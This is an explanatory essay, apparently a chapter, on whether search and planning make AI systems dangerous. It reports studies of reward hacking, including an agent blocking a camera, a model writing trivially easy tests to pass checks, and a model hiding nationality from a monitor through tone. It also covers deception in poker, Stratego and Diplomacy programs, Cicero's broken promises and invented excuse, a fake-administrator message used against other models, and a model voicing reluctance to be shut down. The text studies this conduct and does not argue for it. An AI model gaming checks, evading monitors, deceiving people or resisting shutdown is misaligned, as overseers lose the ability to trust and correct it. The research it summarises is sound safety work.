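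Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more search can't raise the limit without more data. Doubling a limit set by the data takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so a developer with 1,000 would need about a trillion. The experiments matched the predicted dependence on data well, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models.

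The reward model in these experiments scored one piece of text at a time, so the worst that selection could do was return a bad answer, and nobody was harmed. Marklund and colleagues describe most reward hacking in earlier research as benign. The experiments show that more search can make a proxy objective fail, but how serious the failure is depends on what the system can do and what its objective covers.

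### Shortening the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues varied the period over which training optimises. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to set up an exploit now and profit later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), gives credit only for the immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. For an action at step i, training increases one of these totals:

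$$\text{Ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

In the ordinary total, γ is again the discount rate. In MONA's total, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA can still act with the future in mind, but it learns to do so from what the overseer expects to work.

One experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The game ended when the camera detected a box going in, so the designers expected the agent to push in only one. But the agent could score with both by using a box to block the camera. The second point justified up to 100 extra steps, but only if the agent's objective had a long enough horizon, meaning that it counted rewards that far ahead. With accurate approval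 and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the approval was unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to manage the task at all, but at some horizons it could still succeed without cheating.

Two other experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, and its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

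In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewrite alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

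In each language experiment, both methods used the same starting model and the same rewards. Neither experiment gave the model a planning program, but ordinary training still produced schemes in which one step set up the next. A long horizon can therefore add danger through training, even if nobody builds runtime search into the system.

MONA cannot stop an exploit that fits into a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. MONA's protection also depends on keeping actual results out of the approval score. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that based approval on the loan decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The model learned to influence the copy's decisions through the tone of its summaries, and the exploit returned.

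Short horizons can also reduce performance. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought its "Move 37" was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems. They note that it removes a reason for an agent to learn long exploits but does not guarantee that the agent won't attempt them.

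### Carlsmith's conditions and bounded tasks

Carlsmith focuses on systems that combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Strategic awareness concerns the system's world model. The planning condition requires a system to choose plans in pursuit of an objective, but doesn't specify how many it must compare. He also counts any system that behaves enough like a planner for people to predict its behavior by treating it as one. A learned policy could meet that standard, so his argument does not single out runtime search.

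His capability condition covers skill at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. The delivery calculation leaves this out. The same 63% chance of picking an exploit is a nuisance if the exploit falsifies a delivery log, but could be a disaster if it breaks into a power grid.

His three conditions for planning don't include the scope of the objective, so a system can meet them while working on one short task, without any long-term or open-ended goal. The camera experiment suggests that scope deserves separate attention, because changing the horizon changed the behaviour even though the task and rewards stayed the same.

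In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler made limited scope central to a proposal for advanced AI. He argued that it could take the form of many separate services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a document and another might design a machine part, and each would stop when it finished. Such services could still search hard. For example, a design program might compare a million shapes for a bracket while its objective scored only the bracket's weight and strength.

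Carlsmith agrees that tasks such as translation and protein classification don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at current levels of performance. He also allows that strategically aware planners might never become an important part of the economy, despite the strong incentives he sees to build them. Many of Drexler's arguments, he says, concern self-improving or unbounded agents, but Carlsmith's case for the usefulness of planning doesn't rely on such agents.

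A time limit rules out only exploits whose benefits come after the limit. If the delivery program already has access to the log, an objective that covers a single day still rewards editing it. Drexler's approach therefore also depends on not giving each service powers irrelevant to its task.

Bounded services can also combine into an unbounded system. Carlsmith's definition allows for a planner made of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself. Suppose a company uses one service to suggest business strategies, another to forecast each strategy's profits over ten years, and a third to carry out the strategy with the best forecast. Each service finishes its task within minutes, but together they run a consequentialist search with a ten-year objective, which an inspector would miss by checking the services one at a time.

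## Bluffing and broken promises in poker, Stratego and Diplomacy programs

If searching over outcomes leads to deception that nobody programmed, games in which players can hide things are a good place to look for it. Poker players hide their cards, Stratego players hide which piece is which, and players of the board game Diplomacy make private deals that they are free to break. Computer programs play all three well. Some search during play and others only follow a learned policy, so comparing them gives a rough idea of whether the deception depends on the search.

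### Why a good poker player bluffs

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The strategies may involve chance, such as betting with a certain card one time in three. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

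In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn analysed a small version of poker. The deck has only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card. The first player may bet another chip or check, which means betting nothing. If the first player checks, the second player has the same choice. If both check, the higher card wins the pot. A player facing a bet must either fold, which gives up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins.

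Suppose the first player holds the Queen and checks, and the second player bets. The second player has either the Jack or the King, and always bets with the King because it can't lose. Let b be the share of the time that the second player bets with the Jack. The pot now holds three chips, so calling risks one chip to win three. Compared with folding, calling gains on average:

$$\frac{b}{1+b}\times 3 \;-\; \frac{1}{1+b}\times 1 \;=\; \frac{3b-1}{1+b}$$

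This is zero when b is 1/3. If the second player bluffs less often than that, the first player can exploit this by folding every Queen, so the second player wins nothing extra with a King against those hands. If the second player bluffs more often, the first player can exploit this by calling with every Queen.

At equilibrium, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player never bluffed, the first player could break even by checking every hand and folding everything except the King to a bet. If the second player always bet the Jack, they would lose an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand to a first player who checked every hand and called with the Queen and the King.

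The calculation contains only payoffs and probabilities, with no intention to deceive, and it doesn't require the first player to believe anything false. A first player with the Queen who knows the second player's strategy knows that a bet means a Jack one time in four, and still can't do any better. The bluff works because it stops a bet from giving away the card, and in this sense it is closer to keeping a secret than to telling a lie. *Student of Games* (2021) says that in hidden-information games generally, players who want to avoid exploitation must act in ways that don't reveal what they know.

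### Learning to bluff from regret

Real poker has far too many situations to work out by hand. A standard method for computing a strategy is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays both sides of the game many times and adjusts each side's choices. It keeps a separate entry for every information set, which is everything a player can see when making a decision. In Kuhn's game, holding the Jack after the opponent has checked is one information set. Each round has these steps:

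1. The program takes its current strategy, which in the first round gives every action the same probability.
2. At each information set, it calculates the average payoff of each action, assuming that both sides follow the current strategy afterwards.
3. It subtracts the average payoff of the current strategy at that point. The difference is the action's regret, which measures how much better it would have been to take that action every time.
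4. It adds the regret to a running total for the action.
5. For the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

As a formula:

$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v^t(I,a)-v^t(I)\big], \qquad \sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^T(I,a),0)}{\sum_{a'} \max(R^T(I,a'),0)}$$

Here v is the payoff at information set I, R is an action's total regret after T rounds, and σ is its probability in the next round. The payoffs are "counterfactual" because the program weights them by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to I, ignoring the player's own choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this lets the program keep learning about situations it rarely reaches.

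In the first round of Kuhn's game, a second player who bluffs by betting the Jack after a check wins one chip half the time and loses two chips half the time, for an average loss of 0.5. Checking always loses one chip. The current strategy bets half the time and checks half the time, for an average loss of 0.75, so before weighting, betting has a regret of +0.25 and checking a regret of −0.25. In the next round, the program bets every Jack. As the other side learns to call more often, bluffing earns less on average, and once the other side calls more than two-thirds of the time, checking is better. The strategy may keep changing, but its average over all rounds settles near one bluff in three.

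Brown and Sandholm (2016) give the guarantee behind this in *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning*. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from their average strategy.

In 2015, researchers used a faster version, CFR+, to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10^17 states. The solution is an enormous table of probabilities. A program using the table looks up the situation and picks an action at random with the listed probabilities. It bluffs without any runtime search, because CFR+ did all the comparing of outcomes while computing the table.

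### Blueprint and search in Libratus and Pluribus

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount they have, so a table covering every situation would be impossibly large. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at the game in 2017. Before the match, it used regret minimization to compute a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands alike and allowed only certain bet sizes. During the match, it followed the blueprint in the early betting rounds, then built and solved a more detailed model of the rest of the hand, using values from the blueprint to avoid giving the opponent new ways to exploit it.

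Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed in 2019 for six-player games, also computed a blueprint by playing against copies of itself. During a hand, it searched only a limited distance ahead and allowed for several ways each opponent might play from there. *AI Deception* (Peter Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems learned to deceive, includes Pluribus's successful bluffs against people.

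The blueprint already bluffs, because it comes from the same kind of calculation as the strategy for Kuhn's game. Pluribus mostly plays the first betting round straight from the blueprint, so a bluff there usually involves no search. Search also produces bluffs. Before acting, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and it bets with a mix of strong and weak hands so that the bet doesn't reveal which one it has. The search adjusts how often the program bluffs and how much it bets in a particular situation. Without search, the program would play worse but would still bluff.

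### Stratego without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board, except that the Spy, a very weak piece, can capture the strongest piece, the 10, by attacking it. Each side has about 10^66 possible arrangements, compared with about 1,000 possible pairs of starting cards in poker, so the search methods that work for poker are impractical in Stratego.

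DeepMind's DeepNash therefore does no search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by letting it play against itself, without any human games. Learners in such games often chase each other in circles, with each adapting to the other's latest habit. To prevent this, the researchers changed the reward for an action a to:

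$$r - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

with an opposite term for the opponent's action. The penalty grows as the current policy π gives an action more probability than a reference policy does, and η sets its strength. Training makes actions more likely when they do better than average under this reward. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games, this provably leads to an equilibrium.

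DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, a website popular with strong players, and placed third in both its 2022 and all-time rankings. In one game, it chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that looked like a bluff, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the piece. DeepNash also declined to capture a 6 with its hidden 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9.

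Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might. Still, the opponents drew false conclusions and lost pieces as a result. Nobody programmed these tricks, and DeepNash didn't find them by looking ahead during the game. At runtime, a network gives each move a probability, and a clean-up step removes very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. The network could in principle do some look-ahead internally, as with the chess networks, but it wasn't designed to.

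AlphaStar, a StarCraft program, is a less clear case because Carlsmith left open whether it counts as a planner. According to Park and colleagues, AlphaStar learned to send troops to one place as a distraction while preparing to attack elsewhere.

These results count against the idea that unprogrammed deception requires runtime search, because self-play training is enough to produce it when deception wins games. Search can still improve deception, since poker programs play better with search than with their blueprints alone, and better play includes better-judged bluffs.

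### How Cicero negotiates

Deception in Diplomacy is closer to the kind that worries safety researchers, because players make promises in ordinary language. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, and attacks without support often fail, so players need allies, but their agreements aren't binding.

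Meta's program Cicero played this game with people who didn't know that they were playing against an AI. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that training by self-play alone had not worked well even in Diplomacy without messages. The resulting program didn't follow the habits that human allies expected. They therefore kept Cicero's planning close to human play. For each player i, the planner assumes a policy that maximizes:

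$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

The first term is the player's expected score, given what the others do. The second is a penalty for departing from τ, an imitation policy that predicts what a person would do given the board and the conversation so far. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each action's probability is then proportional to:

$$\tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

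where Q is the action's expected score. Suppose people in a certain position attack 10% of the time and hold back 90% of the time, but attacking would raise the expected score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.5, the planner predicts an attack 11% of the time. With λ at 0.05 the figure is 23%, and with λ at 0.01 it is 94%.

After predicting the other players' moves, Cicero chooses its own orders by the same trade-off, but with λ at only 0.003, which lets it depart further from what people would do.

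The planner passes "intents" to a language model that writes the messages. An intent contains the orders Cicero plans to give and, of the orders the recipient might plausibly choose, the ones that would help Cicero most. Cicero recalculates the intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its own orders from the latest version.

Cicero's language model learned from about 12.9 million messages between human players, each labelled with the orders it seemed to imply. To make the labels accurate, the researchers trained the labelling model on data from which they had removed the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies. They estimated that likelihood from how likely a player was to write a message such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn. They applied this filter only to the labelling model's data, so the language model still learned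 from human conversations that included lies.

Several filters then check each message. A set of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter removes messages that make the intended orders look less likely, and it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A third predicts how the recipient would react to each of eight candidate messages and estimates the effect on Cicero's score. If the estimates differ enough, it discards the three worst messages. It is meant to stop Cicero from telling an enemy about a coming attack. This filter is a small consequentialist search over possible messages, and it penalizes candour that would lower Cicero's expected score.

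Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues attributed these results partly to dialogue that was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", though they admitted that some of Cicero's messages contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further, saying Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

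### Promises that Cicero broke

Park and colleagues read the game records and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when Russia asked why, replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

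Cicero can make an honest promise and later break it because the program keeps replanning. Suppose Cicero plans to stay out of the English Channel, because staying out is worth 0.20 and attacking 0.19, and tells England so. A minute later, Germany offers support. When Cicero recalculates, the value of attacking has risen to 0.23, so it attacks.

The promise still has some influence, because the imitation policy uses the conversation, including the promise, to predict what a person would do. If people who have made such a promise keep it 100 times as often as they break it, Cicero's penalty for breaking it is 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014 of expected score. The attack gains 0.03, so Cicero attacks. It would attack even if people kept the promise 10,000 times as often as they broke it, since the penalty would be only about 0.028.

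Cicero could send England a correction, but this would let England defend itself. The third filter would tend to remove such a message because it lowers Cicero's expected score. Cicero also didn't account for how a broken promise would affect its relationships later in the game, so it lacked one of the main reasons people have for keeping their word.

The search does add something here, because Cicero breaks a promise whenever the gain exceeds a small penalty, whereas a policy that only imitated people would break promises about as often as they do. The designers could have made the penalty larger or scored promise-keeping directly, though Cicero would probably have won less often. In terms of the earlier argument, they wanted honesty but gave the planner an objective that mostly left it out.

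Park and colleagues say that replanning cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. Replanning is an awkward explanation, since the plan would have had to change twice. But the language model may have written a message that contradicted the plan. In a test of 126 positions, expert players judged that about 7% of its unfiltered messages contradicted the plan, and in a separate test the filter missed about a third of the contradictions. The transcript doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. The survey defines deception as a pattern of creating false beliefs in pursuit of some other outcome, so Cicero's behaviour may count as deception whichever part was responsible.

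Another of Cicero's lies almost certainly had nothing to do with its planner. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner could not have chosen this story, because intents contain only game orders. The researchers had tried to block made-up personal details with a list of about 100 words and phrases, but the language model had learned from people who explain their absences this way. Imitation learning can therefore also produce falsehoods that nobody programmed.

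*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) attributes Cicero's deception to pursuing goals through conversation in a game where players do worse if they reveal hostile plans. This explanation fits the broken promises better than it fits Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend.

Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game, which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. However, they selected their examples from the records, so the examples don't show how often Cicero deceived people or whether human players did so less. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, confirm that Cicero can win most games but conclude that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. They say mastery would require, among other skills, keeping words and actions consistent and using conversation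 to persuade and deceive. If they are right, Cicero won mainly by planning its moves well, and its deceptions contributed less than the transcripts suggest.

Similar calculations can help the person receiving a proposal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposed moves that are likely to be deceptive.

### Language models at Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without a separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models with no special training for the game a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. Each turn, the models negotiated for three rounds and then submitted orders.

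To measure broken promises, the researchers followed four models through eight games each, always playing France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out a promise from each model's messages, and another judged whether the next orders kept it. The table gives the share of promises broken:

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
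| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Average rates across games ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand when keeping a promise would put them at a strategic disadvantage, since they keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom.

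Incompetence could also explain much of the pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and Mistral Small originally ordered its units to stay put almost 60% of the time. Keeping a promise of support requires a correctly written order, and the models often got these wrong. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of all orders, and the judge counted failures to act as broken promises. The judging was also imprecise. In a check on 50 messages, runs of GPT-4o at different settings agreed 84% of the time. The figures are good evidence that these models' promises were unreliable, but weak evidence that the models meant to deceive.

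Negotiation may also have restrained one of the stronger models. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, o3 gave up some of its advantage to keep good relations, which Cicero's planner had little reason to do.

The study didn't compare the same model with more and less reasoning before each move, so it can't show whether deliberation made promises less reliable. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may play very differently.

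### What game results leave out

All these games reward deception, and their players know it. Someone who bluffs well at poker may be scrupulous at work, and a program that breaks promises in Diplomacy may have learned only that promises in that game are not binding. In poker and Stratego, the programs' objective is also exactly what their designers wanted, which is to win under the rules. Bluffing in those games supports the premise that effective plans often deceive people, but not any claim about objectives that omit something the designers wanted. The Diplomacy program Cicero provides some evidence about such objectives, because its designers wanted honesty as well as victory.

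The programs also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of search. DeepNash and Pluribus play different games, face different opponents and were trained differently, so comparing how often they bluff would provide little evidence about runtime search.

Finally, the world models of the specialized programs cover only the game, so none of them could plan to deceive its operators. Language models know about much more than the game. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, a model played Turkey, which every other power considered an enemy, and had to improve those relationships in a single round of negotiation. It succeeded in 11% of attempts when told to lie and in 31% when told to include a fake administrator's command in its messages. The command worked because the other players were language models that tended to follow instructions, a weakness unrelated to the rules of Diplomacy.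 The researchers supplied this trick, but a model that knew enough about other language models might find it without help.

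## Experiments that give language models more or less reasoning time

Researchers can make a language model reason for longer before it answers without changing the model itself. If runtime search is what makes AI dangerous, and a longer chain of thought means more search, the same model should behave worse the longer it reasons. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. More reasoning made little difference on most safety questions, but with it some models gave more honest advice, some shared less money and some became easier to distract.

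### How much of a chain of thought is search

Suppose a delivery company asks a language model what to tell a customer whose parcel the driver has lost. The model could produce any of three chains of thought, all the same length. It might run a consequentialist search over two candidates, writing that admitting the loss would cost a refund, that blaming the weather would probably work, and that blaming the weather is cheaper. It might only recall a rule, writing that company policy requires an honest report. Or it might restate the question several times and then answer.

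Some reasoning chains follow the four-step loop closely. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o break a decision about sharing money into smaller steps. In one trial, the steps were to clarify the objective, analyse the consequences of sharing, analyse the consequences of not sharing, compare the outcomes, and consider uncertainty while ensuring self-interest.

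Other chains predict what will happen without comparing many plans. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, a puzzle about taking towers of blocks apart to build a new one. The simple version can be solved by finding the tower that holds the next block, moving everything above it to the table, and putting the block in place. A conventional planning program, which searches among sequences of moves, got stuck at about 25 target blocks, while Gemini found the shortest possible plan for some puzzles with more than 100.

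The researchers then put two target blocks in each tower, so that the simple recipe no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of the puzzles, but the share it solved in the fewest possible moves fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model simulates a strategy it has learned and falls back on a less efficient one when that strategy doesn't fit. A long chain of reasoning like this may involve a lot of prediction without much choosing between options.

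A model's written comparison of the options may also not determine its answer. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas. They cut off the reasoning of one model, Gemma 3 27B, before it revealed the decision, and asked a second model to guess the choice. The second model was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to choose honesty, but only about 53% of the time when Gemma chose deception. Many of the reasoning chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

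Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance, which is slightly too strong. If the second model guessed deception for about 53% of the deceptive chains and only 3% of the honest ones, the text did contain information about the decision. But in nearly half the deceptive cases, the second model failed to predict the decision from about 1,000 words of weighing consequences. The length of a chain of thought is therefore only a loose measure of how many outcomes the model compares.

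### More honest advice

*Think Before You Lie* tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for an analysis that a teammate wrote, and the employee would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by correcting the mistake. The models had to either answer at once or first reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

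Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, though this preference weakened as the consequences of honesty got worse. Reasoning made them more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but setting its reasoning level to low, medium or high made a negligible difference. In experiments, people have tended instead to be more honest under time pressure.

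Each model was compared with itself, so differences in training can't explain the change. Yuan and colleagues think reasoning made the models more honest by disturbing their internal state, not through the arguments it contained. In their view, a disturbed model tends to settle on the more stable answer, which is usually the honest one. They found that rewording the dilemma, drawing another answer from the same model, or adding random noise to the network's internal signals turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. Sometimes an instruction to deliberate changed the answer before the model had written any reasoning.

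This counts against the idea that deliberation by itself pushes a model toward deception. It is weaker evidence about search because, if the explanation is right, much of the improvement came from something other than comparing outcomes. A search would also choose the honest option if its objective gave honesty enough weight, so the result is compatible with the view that search is dangerous only when the objective is bad. The models were also giving advice about somebody else's raise and had no task of their own that a lie would have advanced. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's recommendation may not match what it would do under pressure.

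### More easily distracted

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, answer their title's question with a yes, but their main measure has little to do with deception or seeking power. They gave models logic puzzles, then gave them the same puzzles with an irrelevant sentence added. A puzzle about whether somebody is an electrician, for example, gained a remark about tools gleaming in the moonlight. The "alignment loss rate" is the share of the model's accuracy that the extra sentence destroys:

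$$\mathrm{ALR}(L) = \frac{A(L) - A'(L)}{A(L)}$$

Here L is the limit on reasoning length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A is accuracy on the original puzzles, and A′ is accuracy on the disturbed ones. The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, were:

| Reasoning limit | Original puzzles | With irrelevant sentence | Alignment loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 53.7% | 7.3% |
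| 2,048 tokens | 65.5% | 55.2% | 15.7% |
| 4,096 tokens | 69.8% | 58.1% | 16.6% |

The loss rate more than doubles as the model reasons for longer, but the model also solves more puzzles, both with and without a distraction. The improvement is smaller when the question contains a distraction.

The comparison controls for training, because the same Qwen3 model can run with or without reasoning, but it doesn't control for difficulty. The puzzles that a model solves only after long reasoning are probably the ones it barely solves, and any disturbance might make it fail on those. Comparing only the puzzles that the model solves at every reasoning limit would have tested this.

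The size of the effect also varies widely. For GLM-4.6, a larger model that solved nearly every puzzle, the extra sentence lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points without reasoning and by 0.3 with the most reasoning. For Qwen3-14B, the paper's text reports a loss rate rising from 3.1% to 5.4%, but its table of accuracies implies a rise from 2.4% to 12.4%. The figures in the text match the paper's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics problems, so they may be an error.

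Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to attention. As the reasoning gets longer, the original question makes up a smaller part of what the model is processing and has less influence on the answer. When they repeated the question after the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the disturbed logic puzzles rose from 58.1% to 61.4%. Losing track of its instructions could make a model dangerous, but in a different way from a search that finds a harmful plan.

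Other experiments found that reasoning can lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it answered directly, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long reasoning. In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress.

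### Willingness to be switched off

Gema and colleagues also varied reasoning length on 15 sets of safety questions. In one set, Survival Instinct, the model reads something like "we have built a better assistant and will unplug you" and answers whether it is okay with that. As reasoning increased, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek's R1.

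Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to say that it had no preferences about its own operation. With up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning, it often said it was reluctant to stop helping people, though it also questioned whether that reluctance was real or simulated.

This looks like a convergent instrumental goal appearing under deliberation, and of the results on safety attitudes, it best fits the search claim. But the researchers singled out this question set because it showed clear trends, while most of the others gave flat or noisy results. With 15 sets and several models, a few clear trends could appear by chance. Each question has two options, so a model answering at random would accept being switched off about half the time, and 47% is close to that. Longer reasoning may have made Sonnet 4's answers less consistent without strengthening a preference for survival. The model also had no opportunity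 to resist, and stating a preference for survival is very different from acting on it by, for example, copying itself to another server.

### Sharing less money

Li and Shirado's experiments come closer to consequentialist search, because the games have explicit payoffs and a player who compares them will find a reason to be selfish. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to put their points into a common pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. Suppose each player has 100 points. If all four contribute, each ends up with 200. If one keeps their points, that player ends up with 250 and the others with 150.

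GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. Its contribution rate fell sharply with five or six reasoning steps, and was 33% with 15. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision lowered the rate by about 58%. These comparisons all use the same model, so differences in training can't explain the lower rates.

The content of the reasoning steps might explain the drop in contributions. GPT-4o generated the steps from the original instructions, and the example quoted above ends with an instruction to ensure self-interest. The reasoning therefore supplied an objective as well as a comparison. A chain of thought with the same number of steps that ended with "make sure the group does well" might have kept contributions high.

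Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in the public goods game and in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with a similar conflict between private and shared gain. It also shows the average share of its money that each gave away in the dictator game, where the other player has no say:

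| Model | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 95 | 50% |
| o1 | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 96 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23 | 3 | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 100 | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93 | 96 | 32% |

Every reasoning model cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart. But the paired models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek differ in training as well as in how much they reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model tested with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, its cooperation hardly changed in the first two games, but it gave away noticeably less in the third. DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without a separate reasoning stage, which is also a problem for the search claim.

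Selfish play in a game is also not deception or a grab for control. It wasn't a good strategy either when groups of four played ten rounds. All-o1 groups averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding, but the partners then cooperated less and everyone's earnings fell. Players were told only that future interactions were uncertain. A player who looked further ahead, or predicted the others' reactions better, would have had a selfish reason to cooperate, so a model with stronger search might have cooperated more.

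### Tampering with a chess game

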